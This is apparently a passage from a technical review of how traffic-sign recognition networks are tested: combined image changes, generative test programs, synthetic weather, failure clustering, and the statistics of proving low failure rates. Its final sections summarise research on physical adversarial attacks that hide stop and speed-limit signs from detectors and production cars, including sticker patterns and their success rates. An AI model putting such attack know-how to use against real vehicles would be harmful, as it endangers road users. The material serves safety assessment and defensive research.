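Rain often comes with poor light, and a distant sign may be both small and off-centre in its box. Berghoff and colleagues therefore also tested pairs of changes, and most pairs gave lower scores than either change alone. The robustness score was 94.7% for translation, 93.0% for scaling and 85.5% for both together.

If the ranges were the same in all three tests, these figures show that some failures occur only when translation and scaling are combined. Translation alone caused failures in 5.3% of the images and scaling alone in 7.0%, so at most 12.3% failed either single test. The combined test found failures in 14.5%. At least 2.2% of the images therefore passed both single tests but failed the combined one, and testing only single changes would have missed these failures.

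The number of combinations grows quickly as conditions are added. With five levels of strength plus "off", three conditions have 6³ = 216 settings and four have 1,296. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) describes a program that runs only some of these tests and predicts the results of the rest. For three conditions, it measures the network's accuracy at the 91 settings with at most two conditions switched on. It then trains a random forest, a group of decision trees that vote, on those results to predict the accuracy at the other 125 settings.

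If conditions acted independently, the predicted accuracy under several at once would be the product of the accuracies under each. Accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 under three single conditions would give 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50, for all three together. The random forest can also learn from the measured pairs that two conditions together do more or less harm than multiplying their accuracies would predict.

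Traffic signs were one of five tasks in the evaluation. Arif and colleagues tested a GTSRB network with 97.6% accuracy under four conditions from a benchmark related to CURE-TSR: darkening, video compression errors, blur and overexposure. Measuring all 216 settings for three of the conditions on 12,630 test images takes about 2.7 million queries, or 30 hours at 25 queries a second, while measuring 91 settings takes under 13 hours. In most tasks, the program saved further time by stopping a measurement once its result had settled.

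The predictions were accurate enough to find weak areas but not to support a safety claim. For settings with all three conditions at level 3 or higher, the mean predicted accuracy was off by up to 10.9 percentage points in the worst of the five tasks. With an error that large, the program could predict an accuracy of about 96% when the true figure is 85%. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that the program may incorrectly predict effects that appear only when three conditions combine, and they recommend measuring some of those settings too.

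Otte and colleagues instead searched for the most harmful combinations of image changes. Their network marks railway tracks in photographs taken from the front of a train. A search program chose six of 12 possible changes, put them in order and adjusted their strengths, using only the network's outputs. There are 665,280 ways to choose and order the six, before setting their strengths. The order matters because blur softens synthetic snowflakes only if it is applied after them.

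They ran a separate search for each of 30 groups of similar photographs. They measured the overlap between the marked and true track areas, divided by the total area the two cover together. This score fell by 0.65 for photographs taken at night or in tunnels, but by only 0.08 for tracks between yellow fields. The 0.65 drop cannot be attributed purely to combining changes, because they set the limits on single changes using average losses over all photographs, and some single changes may already have been very harmful in the dark.

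The search took about 20 hours for a group of 300 photographs. A tester could use the same method on a sign classifier that returns only labels, because the number of misclassified images in a group gives the search gradual feedback.

### Letting a generative model edit the photograph

A programmer has to write each of these transformations in advance, but image generators can make changes that are hard to program, such as replacing a car with a lorry or adding a dust storm. In *SEFAR*, Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026) built a test program around such a generator. The program starts with a requirement in ordinary language, such as that the car must not accelerate if another vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane.

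1. An expert lists features that should not matter for the requirement, such as the other vehicle's colour, and arranges them from general to specific.
2. An image generator edits one feature in each photograph and leaves the rest of the scene as it was.
3. The program queries the network with the edited images and keeps those that violate the requirement.
4. A model that handles both images and text describes how each failed image differs from its original. The program groups similar descriptions and tests the most common differences in the next round.

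Mozumder and colleagues tested networks for simulated driving, a rover on a campus and rocks on Mars, but report no results for sign classifiers. In the driving task, 39.7% of tests failed when the vehicle ahead was green, compared with 11.3% when it was blue. Across the study, 16.3% of tests failed on average, but this average excludes most of the combinations of requirement and feature that had no failures in the first round.

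The main risk is that the generator also changes something that matters. For example, if it removes the vehicle ahead, the car may accelerate and the test is invalid. Mozumder and colleagues checked for this with other networks, which classified 93.4% of the edited images as still meeting the condition in the requirement. The checking networks for the driving and rover images were only about 95% to 97% accurate. For one feature, just 71.4% of the edited images passed this check, although the researchers' own inspection suggested that most of the rejected ones were valid.

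This check would be especially important for traffic signs. A generator that adds rain to a small photograph might redraw an 80 as a 60, which would make the expected label wrong.

### How realistic are synthetic rain and fog?

A simple program imitates fog by mixing each pixel with grey:

new value = t × old value + (1 − t) × fog brightness,

where t is the share of light from the sign that gets through the fog. Take a black digit with a value of 0.1 on a white background of 0.9, fog with a brightness of 0.7, and t = 0.4. The digit becomes 0.46 and the background 0.78, so the difference between them falls from 0.80 to 0.32. In a full road scene, t falls with distance, but all parts of a cropped sign are about equally far away and one value is enough.

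The formula captures the loss of contrast but not the glare of headlights in fog or the camera's automatic exposure. The rain program that Otte and colleagues used has six settings, including the size, density, angle and speed of the drops, but real rain also leaves water on the windscreen, makes surfaces shine and sets the wipers moving. Darkening a daytime photograph imitates night poorly, because sign faces reflect headlights back towards the car and can look bright against a black background.

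Arif and colleagues measured realism with the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which compares two sets of images using features from a trained network. A lower value means the sets are more alike. In one of their tasks, altered images with a KID of up to about 0.06 generally looked valid to them. But they also found that of two images with equal KID values, one could be recognisable and the other not.

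A more basic limitation is that the measure, as Arif and colleagues used it, doesn't show whether synthetic weather is realistic. They compared altered images with unaltered ones, so the result is how far synthetic darkness is from ordinary daylight. Real photographs taken in the dark would also be far from daylight ones. To judge realism, a tester would have to compare the synthetic images with real photographs taken in the same condition.

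None of the studies in this section made that comparison for traffic signs. The closest evidence comes from Sielemann and colleagues, whose networks were trained only on rendered signs and successfully recognized signs in real GTSRB photographs. But GTSRB has only daytime photographs, so this is weak evidence about rain, fog or night.

To check directly whether synthetic rain is a good substitute for real rain, a tester could use photographs of the same signs in dry and rainy weather. The tester would add synthetic rain to the dry photographs and see whether the network fails on the same signs as it does in real rain. Similar overall error rates would not be enough, because the network could be failing on different signs for different reasons. Until someone has made this check, a failure under synthetic rain is a good reason to test in real rain, but a pass is only weak evidence that the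 network can recognize signs in real rain.

### Grouping failures and retraining

A large test can produce thousands of misread images, which are slow to inspect one by one. Berghoff and colleagues looked for ranges of changes in which failures were common, and found that direct sunlight and very low brightness were two weaknesses of the self-trained network. This method works when the tester made the changes and knows their strengths, but it doesn't help with ordinary photographs that the network misread for unknown reasons.

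Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs*, developed SAFE, a program that groups such failures by appearance. It runs every misread image through a separate public network trained on everyday photographs and records 512 numbers that describe the image's visual features. It reduces these to 256 and looks for dense clusters of images with similar numbers. An engineer then views about five images from each cluster and tries to name what they have in common.

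SAFE needs nothing from the tested network except a list of the images it misread. In the traffic-sign experiment, the network misread more than 2,300 of 12,631 test images. SAFE usually formed about nine groups from these, so an engineer would look at about 45 images instead of thousands. But it leaves out most isolated failures as noise, and a rare failure can still be dangerous. Attaoui and colleagues checked whether the groups had real common causes only for simulated pictures of faces and eyes, where they knew the settings behind each picture. For the traffic signs, they tested only whether the groups helped with retraining.

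Retraining requires the developer's cooperation. The program selected new images that resembled the groups of failures and added them to the training set. It selected 597 for the sign network. The table compares the results of this and other ways of choosing new images. The error counts are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Images added for retraining | Accuracy | Wrong images out of 12,631 |
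|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 81.65% | about 2,318 |
| Chosen at random | 92.73% | about 918 |
| Chosen with a white-box grouping method | 93.03% | about 880 |
| Chosen with SAFE | 93.47% | about 825 |

Most of the gain came from retraining with more images, whichever ones the developer chose. Grouping the failures beat random selection by 0.74 percentage points. This difference was statistically significant over ten runs but small, and the original network was very weak by GTSRB standards. A network with 99.9% accuracy would misread only about 13 of the benchmark's test images, too few to form useful groups, so a tester would have to group failures on altered images instead.

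The experiment also doesn't show that the improvement carries over to new test images. Attaoui and colleagues grouped the network's errors on a set of test images, retrained it on images chosen to resemble those errors, and then measured its accuracy on the same test set. Accuracy on other photographs may therefore be lower than 93.47%. A fresh test would need photographs of physical signs that appear in neither the training set nor the groups of failures. For weather, it would also need rain or fog from a different source than the retraining images, because a network can learn to recognize signs behind one program's simulated raindrops without getting better at reading them in real rain.

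## How many tests does a claim about the failure rate need?

A test on fresh photographs estimates how often a network fails, not how close the nearest failure is to a given image. The search on the Nexar traffic-light network found a misread version of each of the 500 photographs it tried, yet the network classified more than 90% of unaltered photographs correctly. A network could also withstand every small change to a clear photograph and still misread most signs against a low sun. A claim such as "the car misreads fewer than one sign in 10,000" is about frequency in use, so a tester can support it only by counting results on inputs that represent that use.

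### What a run of clean passes proves

Suppose a network misreads an unknown share p of the signs that a car will meet. A tester picks n of those signs at random, each independently of the others, and the network reads them all correctly. It reads one sign correctly with probability 1 − p, so the probability of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester rules out every p that would have made a clean run very unlikely, with a probability of 5% or less:

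(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the upper limit on the failure rate is about

3 / n.

| Clean passes | Upper limit on the failure rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 12,630 (a perfect score on the GTSRB test set) | 2.4 in 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

The 95% confidence level describes the test procedure, under which a network whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would still pass about one time in 20. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6.

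Three million queries take only 33 hours at 25 a second. It is much harder to find three million independent signs, photograph them and label them correctly. The entire GTSRB dataset contains images of just over 1,700 signs.

A network also has to be much better than the claim to pass reliably. In a test of 30,000 signs with no failures allowed, a network that misreads one in 20,000 passes only 22% of the time, although it is twice as good as the claim of one in 10,000. A network that misreads one in 100,000 passes 74% of the time. The tester can make good networks more likely to pass by allowing a few failures, but then needs more signs. A claim of one in a million takes 3.0 million tests if no failures are allowed, 4.7 million if one is allowed and 6.3 million if two are. The tester has to choose the allowed number in advance to avoid the temptation to keep adding tests after each failure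 until the result looks good.

When a test produces failures, the tester can calculate both a lower and an upper limit on the failure rate. The best entry on the GTSRB leaderboard misread about 37 of 12,630 images, or 0.29%. The lower limit is the failure rate at which the probability of 37 or more errors is 2.5%, and the upper limit is the rate at which the probability of 37 or fewer is 2.5%. This exact binomial interval runs from 0.21% to 0.40%. Like the zero-failure limit, it assumes the images are independent.

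### Thirty photographs of one sign

The GTSRB test images are not independent, since they probably show only 421 signs with 30 images each. In the worst case, the network reads either all 30 images of a sign correctly or none of them, so 29 of the 30 add no information. A perfect score then counts as only 421 successful independent tests, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 / 421, or about 0.7%, which is 30 times the limit for 12,630 independent images.

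The truth lies between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between errors on two images of the same sign, the 12,630 images are worth about

12,630 / (1 + 29ρ)

independent ones. A correlation of 0.5 leaves about 815. The 2011 committee's cluster of errors on one overexposed priority sign shows that the correlation is not zero.

The same problem affects the interval for the 37 errors. Suppose they came from ten signs. The tester could then report that the network misread 10 of the 421 signs at least once, or 2.4%, with an interval from 1.1% to 4.3%. This rate may matter more on the road than the share of misread images, because a car passes a sign once and takes many pictures of it. Even the 421 signs aren't fully independent, because one car recorded all of them with one camera in three months of one year.

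### Tests that do not count towards a rate

The formula also fails if the tester picks images because they are likely to cause errors. A search that misleads a network on 90% of photographs does not show that the network fails 90%, or even 1%, of the time. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) objects that such searches ignore how likely each input is in real use, so a developer may spend the test budget on failures that hardly ever occur. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) separates debug testing, which looks for as many failures as possible so that developers can fix them, from assessment testing, which estimates how often failures will occur. A developer needs both kinds of testing but can't add their results together.

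Once a network has been retrained because of its errors on a test set, as in the SAFE experiment, that set can no longer serve as an independent test. Earlier test runs without failures don't count either, because they tested the old network. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) likewise argued that repairing an ordinary program can introduce a new fault worse than the old one. They saw no way to gain confidence in the repair except another long run without failures. The risk is at least as great for a network, because retraining can change any of its weights and so affect its answers on every kind of sign.

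Choosing among many networks has a similar effect. Suppose a developer tests 20 networks that are all exactly at the permitted failure rate, and each has a 5% chance of passing the test with no failures. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one network passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The developer would need to test the chosen network again on new signs.

### The operational profile

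The operational profile is the probability of each kind of input in real use. The failure rate in use is the average of the error rates under each condition, weighted by how often the condition occurs. The table shows an invented example.

| Condition | Share of signs met | Error rate | Contribution to failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Rain | 8% | 1% | 0.08% |
| Low sun | 2% | 10% | 0.20% |
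| All | 100% | | 0.37% |

A test set with equal numbers of photographs from each condition would give an error rate of 3.7%, ten times the rate in use. A set recorded only on clear days would give 0.1%, just over a quarter of the rate in use. More than half of the errors in use happen in low sun, although only one sign in 50 is seen in those conditions.

Collecting equal numbers of photographs for each condition can still be sensible, as long as the tester weights the results afterwards. In a random sample of 10,000 signs, only about 200 would be in low sun. If the network misread 20 of them, the interval for its error rate there would be 6% to 15%. If a third of the 10,000 photographs were taken in low sun, the interval at the same error rate would shrink to about 9% to 11%.

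A failure rate depends on both the network and the profile, which is the mix of conditions in which the network is used. If a commuter who drives west every evening meets 4% of signs in low sun and 88% on clear days, the same network fails on 0.57% of signs. Littlewood and Strigini observed that users of the same operating system experience very different reliability.

The profile also shows how much an untested condition could add to the failure rate. If 0.5% of signs appear in fog and nobody has tested the network in fog, it could misread all of them. That would add 0.5 percentage points, more than the whole failure rate in the table. GTSRB contains no night photographs, so even a perfect score on it would not show how often the network fails at night.

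### Combining local robustness with a profile

Conditions such as "rain" are broad, and a network's error rate may vary a lot within one. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, use the same weighted sum with thousands of tiny regions, called cells, instead of a few conditions:

failure rate = Σ (probability that an input falls in cell i) × (share of cell i that the network misreads).

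Their main example has two classes of points on a square with sides of length 1. The method has five steps.

1. The tester measures how close the nearest points of different classes are and makes the cells smaller than that, so that each cell should have only one correct label. Here the distance was 0.004013 and the cells were 0.004 wide, which gave 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
2. A program estimates the operational profile from recorded data. It places a smooth bump on each data point and adds the bumps up, so cells in crowded areas get more weight. This step needs no labels.
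3. Each cell gets its correct label from the data points in it. If a cell is empty, the program queries the network at random points in the cell and takes the most common answer as correct. If a cell contains points of both classes, the program treats the whole cell as misread.
4. The program queries the network at random points in each cell and records the share of wrong answers.
5. It multiplies each share by the cell's weight and adds the results.

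Simple random sampling needs only labels from the network, so a black-box tester can use it. But it takes many queries when errors are rare: a cell with an error share of one in a million needs millions. For images, Zhao and colleagues used multilevel splitting, which reaches a rare event in stages. If one sample in ten gets past each stage, six stages reach an event with a probability of one in a million. At 1,000 samples per stage, that takes 6,000 samples. The method requires a measure of which samples have come closer to an error, and the network's scores are the obvious source.

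The table compares the method's results with the ordinary error on test data.

| Data | Test error | All cells weighted equally | Weighted by the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse points | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense points | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST digits | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR10 photographs | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

The profile matters most for MNIST, where it cuts the estimate by two thirds. In the main example it raises the estimate, because most errors occur along the boundary between the two classes, which runs through a crowded part of the square.

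The first three rows are a reason for caution, because the new estimate is lower than the test error in all three, and nearly ten times lower for the sparse points. If the test points follow the operational profile, as the method assumes, the test error is already a direct estimate of the failure rate, and the two figures should agree. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to the networks' robustness. Another possible cause is the rule for empty cells. If the network misreads an entire empty cell, its wrong answer wins the vote and the program records the cell as free of errors. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is a strong assumption where a network performs very badly in some region.

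The published confidence limits are also doubtful. Zhao and colleagues list a variance of 0.000004 and an upper limit of 0.4899% for their main example. Their formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the estimate, which would give 0.88%. The published limit fits only if the listed figure is the standard deviation rather than the variance. Either way, the limit covers only sampling error, not the chance that one of the assumptions is wrong.

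Several of those assumptions would be hard to defend for traffic signs. The recorded data must represent real use, but GTSRB does not, because of how its makers selected the images. Inputs within a cell must be evenly spread, but real changes in light follow their own patterns. The errors in estimating different cells must be independent.

Another obstacle is that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels, as it does for the grids in DeepGame. For MNIST and CIFAR10, Zhao and colleagues trained a second network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers. They divided this smaller space into cells and tested only those with the most weight, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR10. At the listed times per cell, testing them one after another takes about 20 hours for MNIST and 43 hours for CIFAR10.

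Dong and colleagues replaced the heaviest cells with a random sample of regions. They tested the method on a small wheeled robot that detects five kinds of traffic sign: stop, parking, cycle, crossing and one-way. They trained one detector normally and another on adversarial examples to make it more robust. The second detector's average precision, a measure of how well it finds and classifies signs, fell from 0.98 to about 0.81. They concluded that such training can make a network less reliable overall when it reduces accuracy this much. A robustness score alone does not show this, because it leaves out images that the network misread from the start.

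### Testing several regions at once

A region around one photograph can include images whose correct label is different, and for those images a change of label isn't an error. Downing and Bultan (2025), in *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks*, address this by testing regions around many correctly classified images together. Their program discards any apparent failure that lies in the regions of two images with different labels. On one MNIST network, it reported 15,573 failures in 20 minutes and discarded 279 of them for this reason.

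The program samples only the outer surface of each region, at a fixed L2 distance from the original image. This omits the interior, but in high dimensions most of a ball's volume lies near its surface. With 784 dimensions, one for each pixel of an MNIST image, 86% of the volume of a ball with radius 4 lies more than 3.99 from its centre. If a sample has a pixel value outside the permitted range, the program moves that value to the nearest permitted one.

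Downing and Bultan also record which class the network confuses with which. They tested a network with 98.08% accuracy on a Chinese collection with 58 types of sign. In two hours, the program found 390 cases in which the network misread a warning sign with an exclamation mark as a crosswalk sign. A safety engineer can use such a list to look for dangerous confusions.

The counts are useful for comparing networks. With the same 1,000 MNIST images and the same radius, the program found 10,798 failures in one network and 554 in another, which strongly suggests that the second is more robust to this kind of change. But the counts don't give a failure rate in use, because the tester chose the radius, the program deliberately sampled where errors are more likely, and random noise on every pixel is unlike the variation in images taken on the road.

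### Very low failure rates

Even with a perfect profile and independent tests, 3 / n becomes a severe limit when a failure can kill people. Civil aviation often requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test software against a similar target, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. The table shows how long testers would expect to wait for a single failure.

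| Copies tested at the same time | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure is still too few for a precise estimate, so a real test would take longer.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a run without failures. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failing will survive another t hours is

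t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The chance of passing the same number of tests again without a failure is therefore only 50%. Suppose a sign classifier has passed three million independent tests, and 100,000 cars then use it, each encountering 30 signs a day. The fleet encounters three million signs a day, as many as in the whole test. The probability that it misreads no signs on the first day is 50%, and the probability that it misreads none in the first month is 1 in 31, or about 3%.

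In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to whole cars, asking how many miles a self-driving car would have to cover to demonstrate its reliability. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure formula, a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 270 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. If the developer changed the software during that time, the earlier miles would strictly be evidence only about the old version.

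### Can other evidence fill the gap?

Engineers have some idea of a system's reliability before they test it, because they know how they built it and how similar systems have performed. Littlewood and Strigini accept this in principle, but found that it helps little in practice. If a development method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, and the observer had no prior view of it, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1) / (n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the new product misses its target. They also calculated that an observer who wants to expect a million hours without failure, but can test for only a thousand, must believe in the million hours almost from the start.

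Zhao and colleagues intended their cell method partly as a source of such prior evidence. They criticise calculations like Kalra and Paddock's for ignoring what engineers know about a car's components, and propose combining component tests with road data. That could shorten the road test, but only if the component estimate is sound. The assumptions behind that estimate are much harder to check than a count of miles.

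Another reply is that testers can find faults, repair them and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this to a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed faults. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. Frequent faults show up first, and each remaining one takes longer to find. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold while the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold.

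Redundancy does not reduce the testing needed, because to show that joint failures are rare enough, testers would have to measure them directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider three separately written programs that vote, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing on an input. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail together is about three in a trillion, so at one input a second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, the probability of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1%.

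Programs are also unlikely to fail independently, because some inputs are harder than others for all of them. The same applies to networks, since the GTSRB committee averaged several of them and still made errors on the priority sign.

For sign classifiers, the most promising way to make so many tests practical is to run them faster. Butler and Finelli showed that testing becomes feasible if a system receives inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. They dismissed this for flight control, where the software handles ten or more inputs a second, but a car may meet only one sign a minute. Testing a sign classifier to their aviation target would still take about 1,900 years at ten tests a second, but less than two years with a bank of processors that classified 10,000 images a second.

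Those two years would require about 600 billion images, each of an independently chosen sign with a correct label. Only a simulator could supply so many, and the claim would then depend on how well the simulator reproduces real roads. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their earlier argument and agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible. In their view, the main doubt then becomes whether the test equipment and the test oracle can be trusted. For example, if one label in 10,000 is wrong, a network that reads every sign correctly will appear to fail 100 times in a million tests. A person can recheck those apparent failures, but will miss any case where a wrong label matches the network's wrong answer, because the test records it as a pass.

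According to Littlewood and Strigini, some experts reject failure probabilities for design faults altogether, while others argue that software should be certified on good practice alone because very low failure rates can't be proved. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for validation at its strictest safety level, but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini defend the use of probabilities because they show when the evidence is too weak to support the claim.

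They also reject the idea that testing has one fixed numerical limit, because what a tester can show depends on the system, the money available and the confidence required. In their 1993 paper, they cite a British nuclear guideline under which safety analysts could never assume that software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. For a sign classifier, supporting a claim at that level takes about 30,000 independent signs with no failures, a large but realistic number. In the fleet of 100,000 cars, a network exactly at that limit would misread 300 signs a day.

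## Do failures found in images occur with real signs and production cars?

Some failures do, but those found in digital images often disappear on the road. The tests described so far submit chosen pixels directly to a network. A car's camera photographs a physical sign from a changing distance and angle, and the car may combine many frames before showing the driver an icon. Researchers have disagreed since 2017 about how much these failures carry over to the road.

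### The dispute over distance and angle

According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Kurakin and colleagues made the first adversarial examples that worked outside the computer, in 2016. They printed altered images, photographed the prints with a phone and found that a network still misread them. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues objected that these photographs were single close-ups, whereas a car's camera captures a sign from many positions as the car approaches.

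They worked with two networks to which they had full access. One was YOLO, a detector that finds and labels objects in a whole scene, and the other was a classifier trained on GTSRB and some photographs of American stop signs. They altered photographs of stop signs to mislead each network, printed the altered and unaltered versions on A4 paper, and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because the prints were small, they considered these distances equivalent to a few metres for a full-size sign. The table shows how often YOLO recognised the stop sign in some of these tests. All the figures are for YOLO, even where the prints were made to mislead the classifier, so they don't show how the classifier would have done.

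| Print shown to YOLO | At 0.5 m | At 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| First set, unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| First set, altered in many small steps to mislead YOLO | 29% | 27% |
| Second set, unaltered | 67% | 30% |
| Second set, altered with the fast gradient sign method to mislead the classifier | 47% | 7% |

At 0.5 metres, the prints made to mislead YOLO cut its success by more than half. At 1.5 metres they made almost no difference, probably because the fine pattern had blurred. However, the detector missed 72% of the unaltered prints at that distance, so the test had little room to show any effect. By contrast, the prints made to mislead the classifier reduced YOLO's success more from farther away. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the coarser patterns on those prints and conclude that a pattern works best at one particular distance.

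They also attached altered prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with the detector running. In one case, the detector labelled the sign a sports ball in two frames and read it correctly in all the others. They argued that a car could correct such errors by taking a majority vote over recent frames. They tested the effect of angle with only one poster.

These experiments show that a pattern made for one photograph seldom works from other positions. They don't rule out a pattern that works from many distances, because Lu and colleagues did not try to make one. Lu and colleagues left open whether such a pattern is possible, and suggested that if it isn't, adversarial examples might be a curiosity with little practical impact.

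### A printed traffic light

Wicker and colleagues tried to refute this argument. They photographed traffic lights in Oxford, used their search to find altered versions that YOLO misread, and printed one of them. When they photographed the print from several angles and distances, YOLO labelled the traffic light as an oven, a microwave or a television screen. It labelled the traffic lights in the comparison photographs correctly.

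A few such photographs are enough to disprove the claim that a change of viewpoint always removes the effect. But Lu and colleagues claimed only that a network reads most frames correctly, and refuting that requires knowing how often it misreads them. Wicker and colleagues don't state how many photographs they took or what share YOLO misread. Even if they took eight and YOLO misread them all, a wide range of true rates would be possible. At a rate of 69%, for example, YOLO would still misread all eight about 5% of the time. The result would also apply to only one print.

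Wicker and colleagues argue that their printed examples still fool the network because SIFT finds the same keypoints at any scale or rotation. But SIFT only suggests which pixels to change, and the network does not share this property, so nothing guarantees that it will misread the same print from another distance. The print also included the scene around the traffic light, so the test does not show what would happen if someone altered only the light.

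### Stickers on a stop sign

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) provided stronger evidence. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, in a pattern designed to work from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled the sign as a speed limit, the wrong label they had chosen, in 100% of the laboratory images and 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving vehicle. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, describes another version in which a printed poster covers the whole sign.

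A majority vote over frames, which Lu and colleagues had proposed as a defence, would not correct an error that occurs in more than five out of six frames. But the sticker study tested a classifier, which only has to name the sign in an image it is given, whereas a car must first find the sign in the scene.

Lu and colleagues raised this point in October 2017 in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. The sticker team had shared its data with them and commented on the manuscript. Two months later, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) reported that they had made physical objects that fooled two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, although the alterations had to be large. After that, the main open question was whether such signs would also affect a production car.

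### Thirty tests on four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested physical attacks on traffic-sign recognition in four production cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. Earlier studies had each tested at most one car model.

They started with the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States in 2023 and found evidence of camera-based sign recognition for 13 of them. They then borrowed or rented four of these five models, all from model year 2023 or 2024: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they don't reveal which four and call them C1 to C4.

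The team used stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. C1 reads only stop signs, C3 and C4 read only speed limits, and C2 reads both, so there were five functions to test. For each function, the team tried to hide the sign, that is, to alter it so that the car would not report it.

Wang and colleagues looked for published methods whose altered signs had also worked, in physical tests, on networks other than the one used to make them. Three methods for hiding signs qualified, namely RP2 (from the sticker team's later work on detectors), SIB and FTE. None had public code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. The rebuilt versions were about as strong as the originals or stronger. On the kinds of network used in the original papers, RP2 succeeded 60.5% of the time (63.5% as published), SIB 84.5% (60.5%) and FTE 98.7% (98.8%).

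The team used two surrogate networks, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, to prepare the altered signs. They tested all 30 combinations of five functions, three methods and two surrogates. For each combination, they drove the car towards the sign three times at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres away, on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. They counted a success if the car failed to show the sign when the driver needed it, either before reaching a stop sign or when passing a speed limit sign. All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

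| Method | Success on other networks in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the altered sign had no effect in any run. The other two hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs, but C2 read every altered speed limit sign. Laboratory success rates were also a poor guide to which method would work. FTE had the highest published rate but failed on every car, although its inventors had reported success against one production car of an unnamed model.

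### The limits of the sample

Three runs per combination are very few. Wang and colleagues state that they can't calculate statistical significance for a single combination because its runs all had the same result, but the exact binomial limits used earlier for test sets still apply. If a car misses a sign on 63% of passes, there is still a 5% chance that it detects the sign three times in a row. Zero successes in three runs therefore rules out very little, and three successes out of three is compatible with any success rate above about 37%. Together, the 84 runs without a success are much stronger evidence, although repeated runs with the same car and sign are not independent.

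Wang and colleagues estimate that their results represent at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts all sales by five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four. By their sales figures, the four brands account for between 19% and 30% of systems sold, depending on which brand they left out. Other models from the same brand may also have different cameras or software.

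The low speed probably made it harder to hide a sign. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but less than four at 30 mph, so the tests gave it far more time to recognise the sign than it would have in traffic. The tests were also done only in bright sunlight. They don't show whether a car would mistake one sign for another, such as a 30 for an 80, because the team only tried to hide signs from the car.

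### Cars that remember a sign until they pass it

While investigating the low success rate, Wang and colleagues found that some of the cars keep signs in memory. They parked each car, showed it a roadside sign for one or three seconds, and took the sign away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove the car past the spot where the sign had been. Even after 60 seconds, C2, C3 and C4 displayed the speed limit when they reached the spot, and C2 kept displaying the stop sign until it had passed. C1 did not respond to the removed sign in any of the tests.

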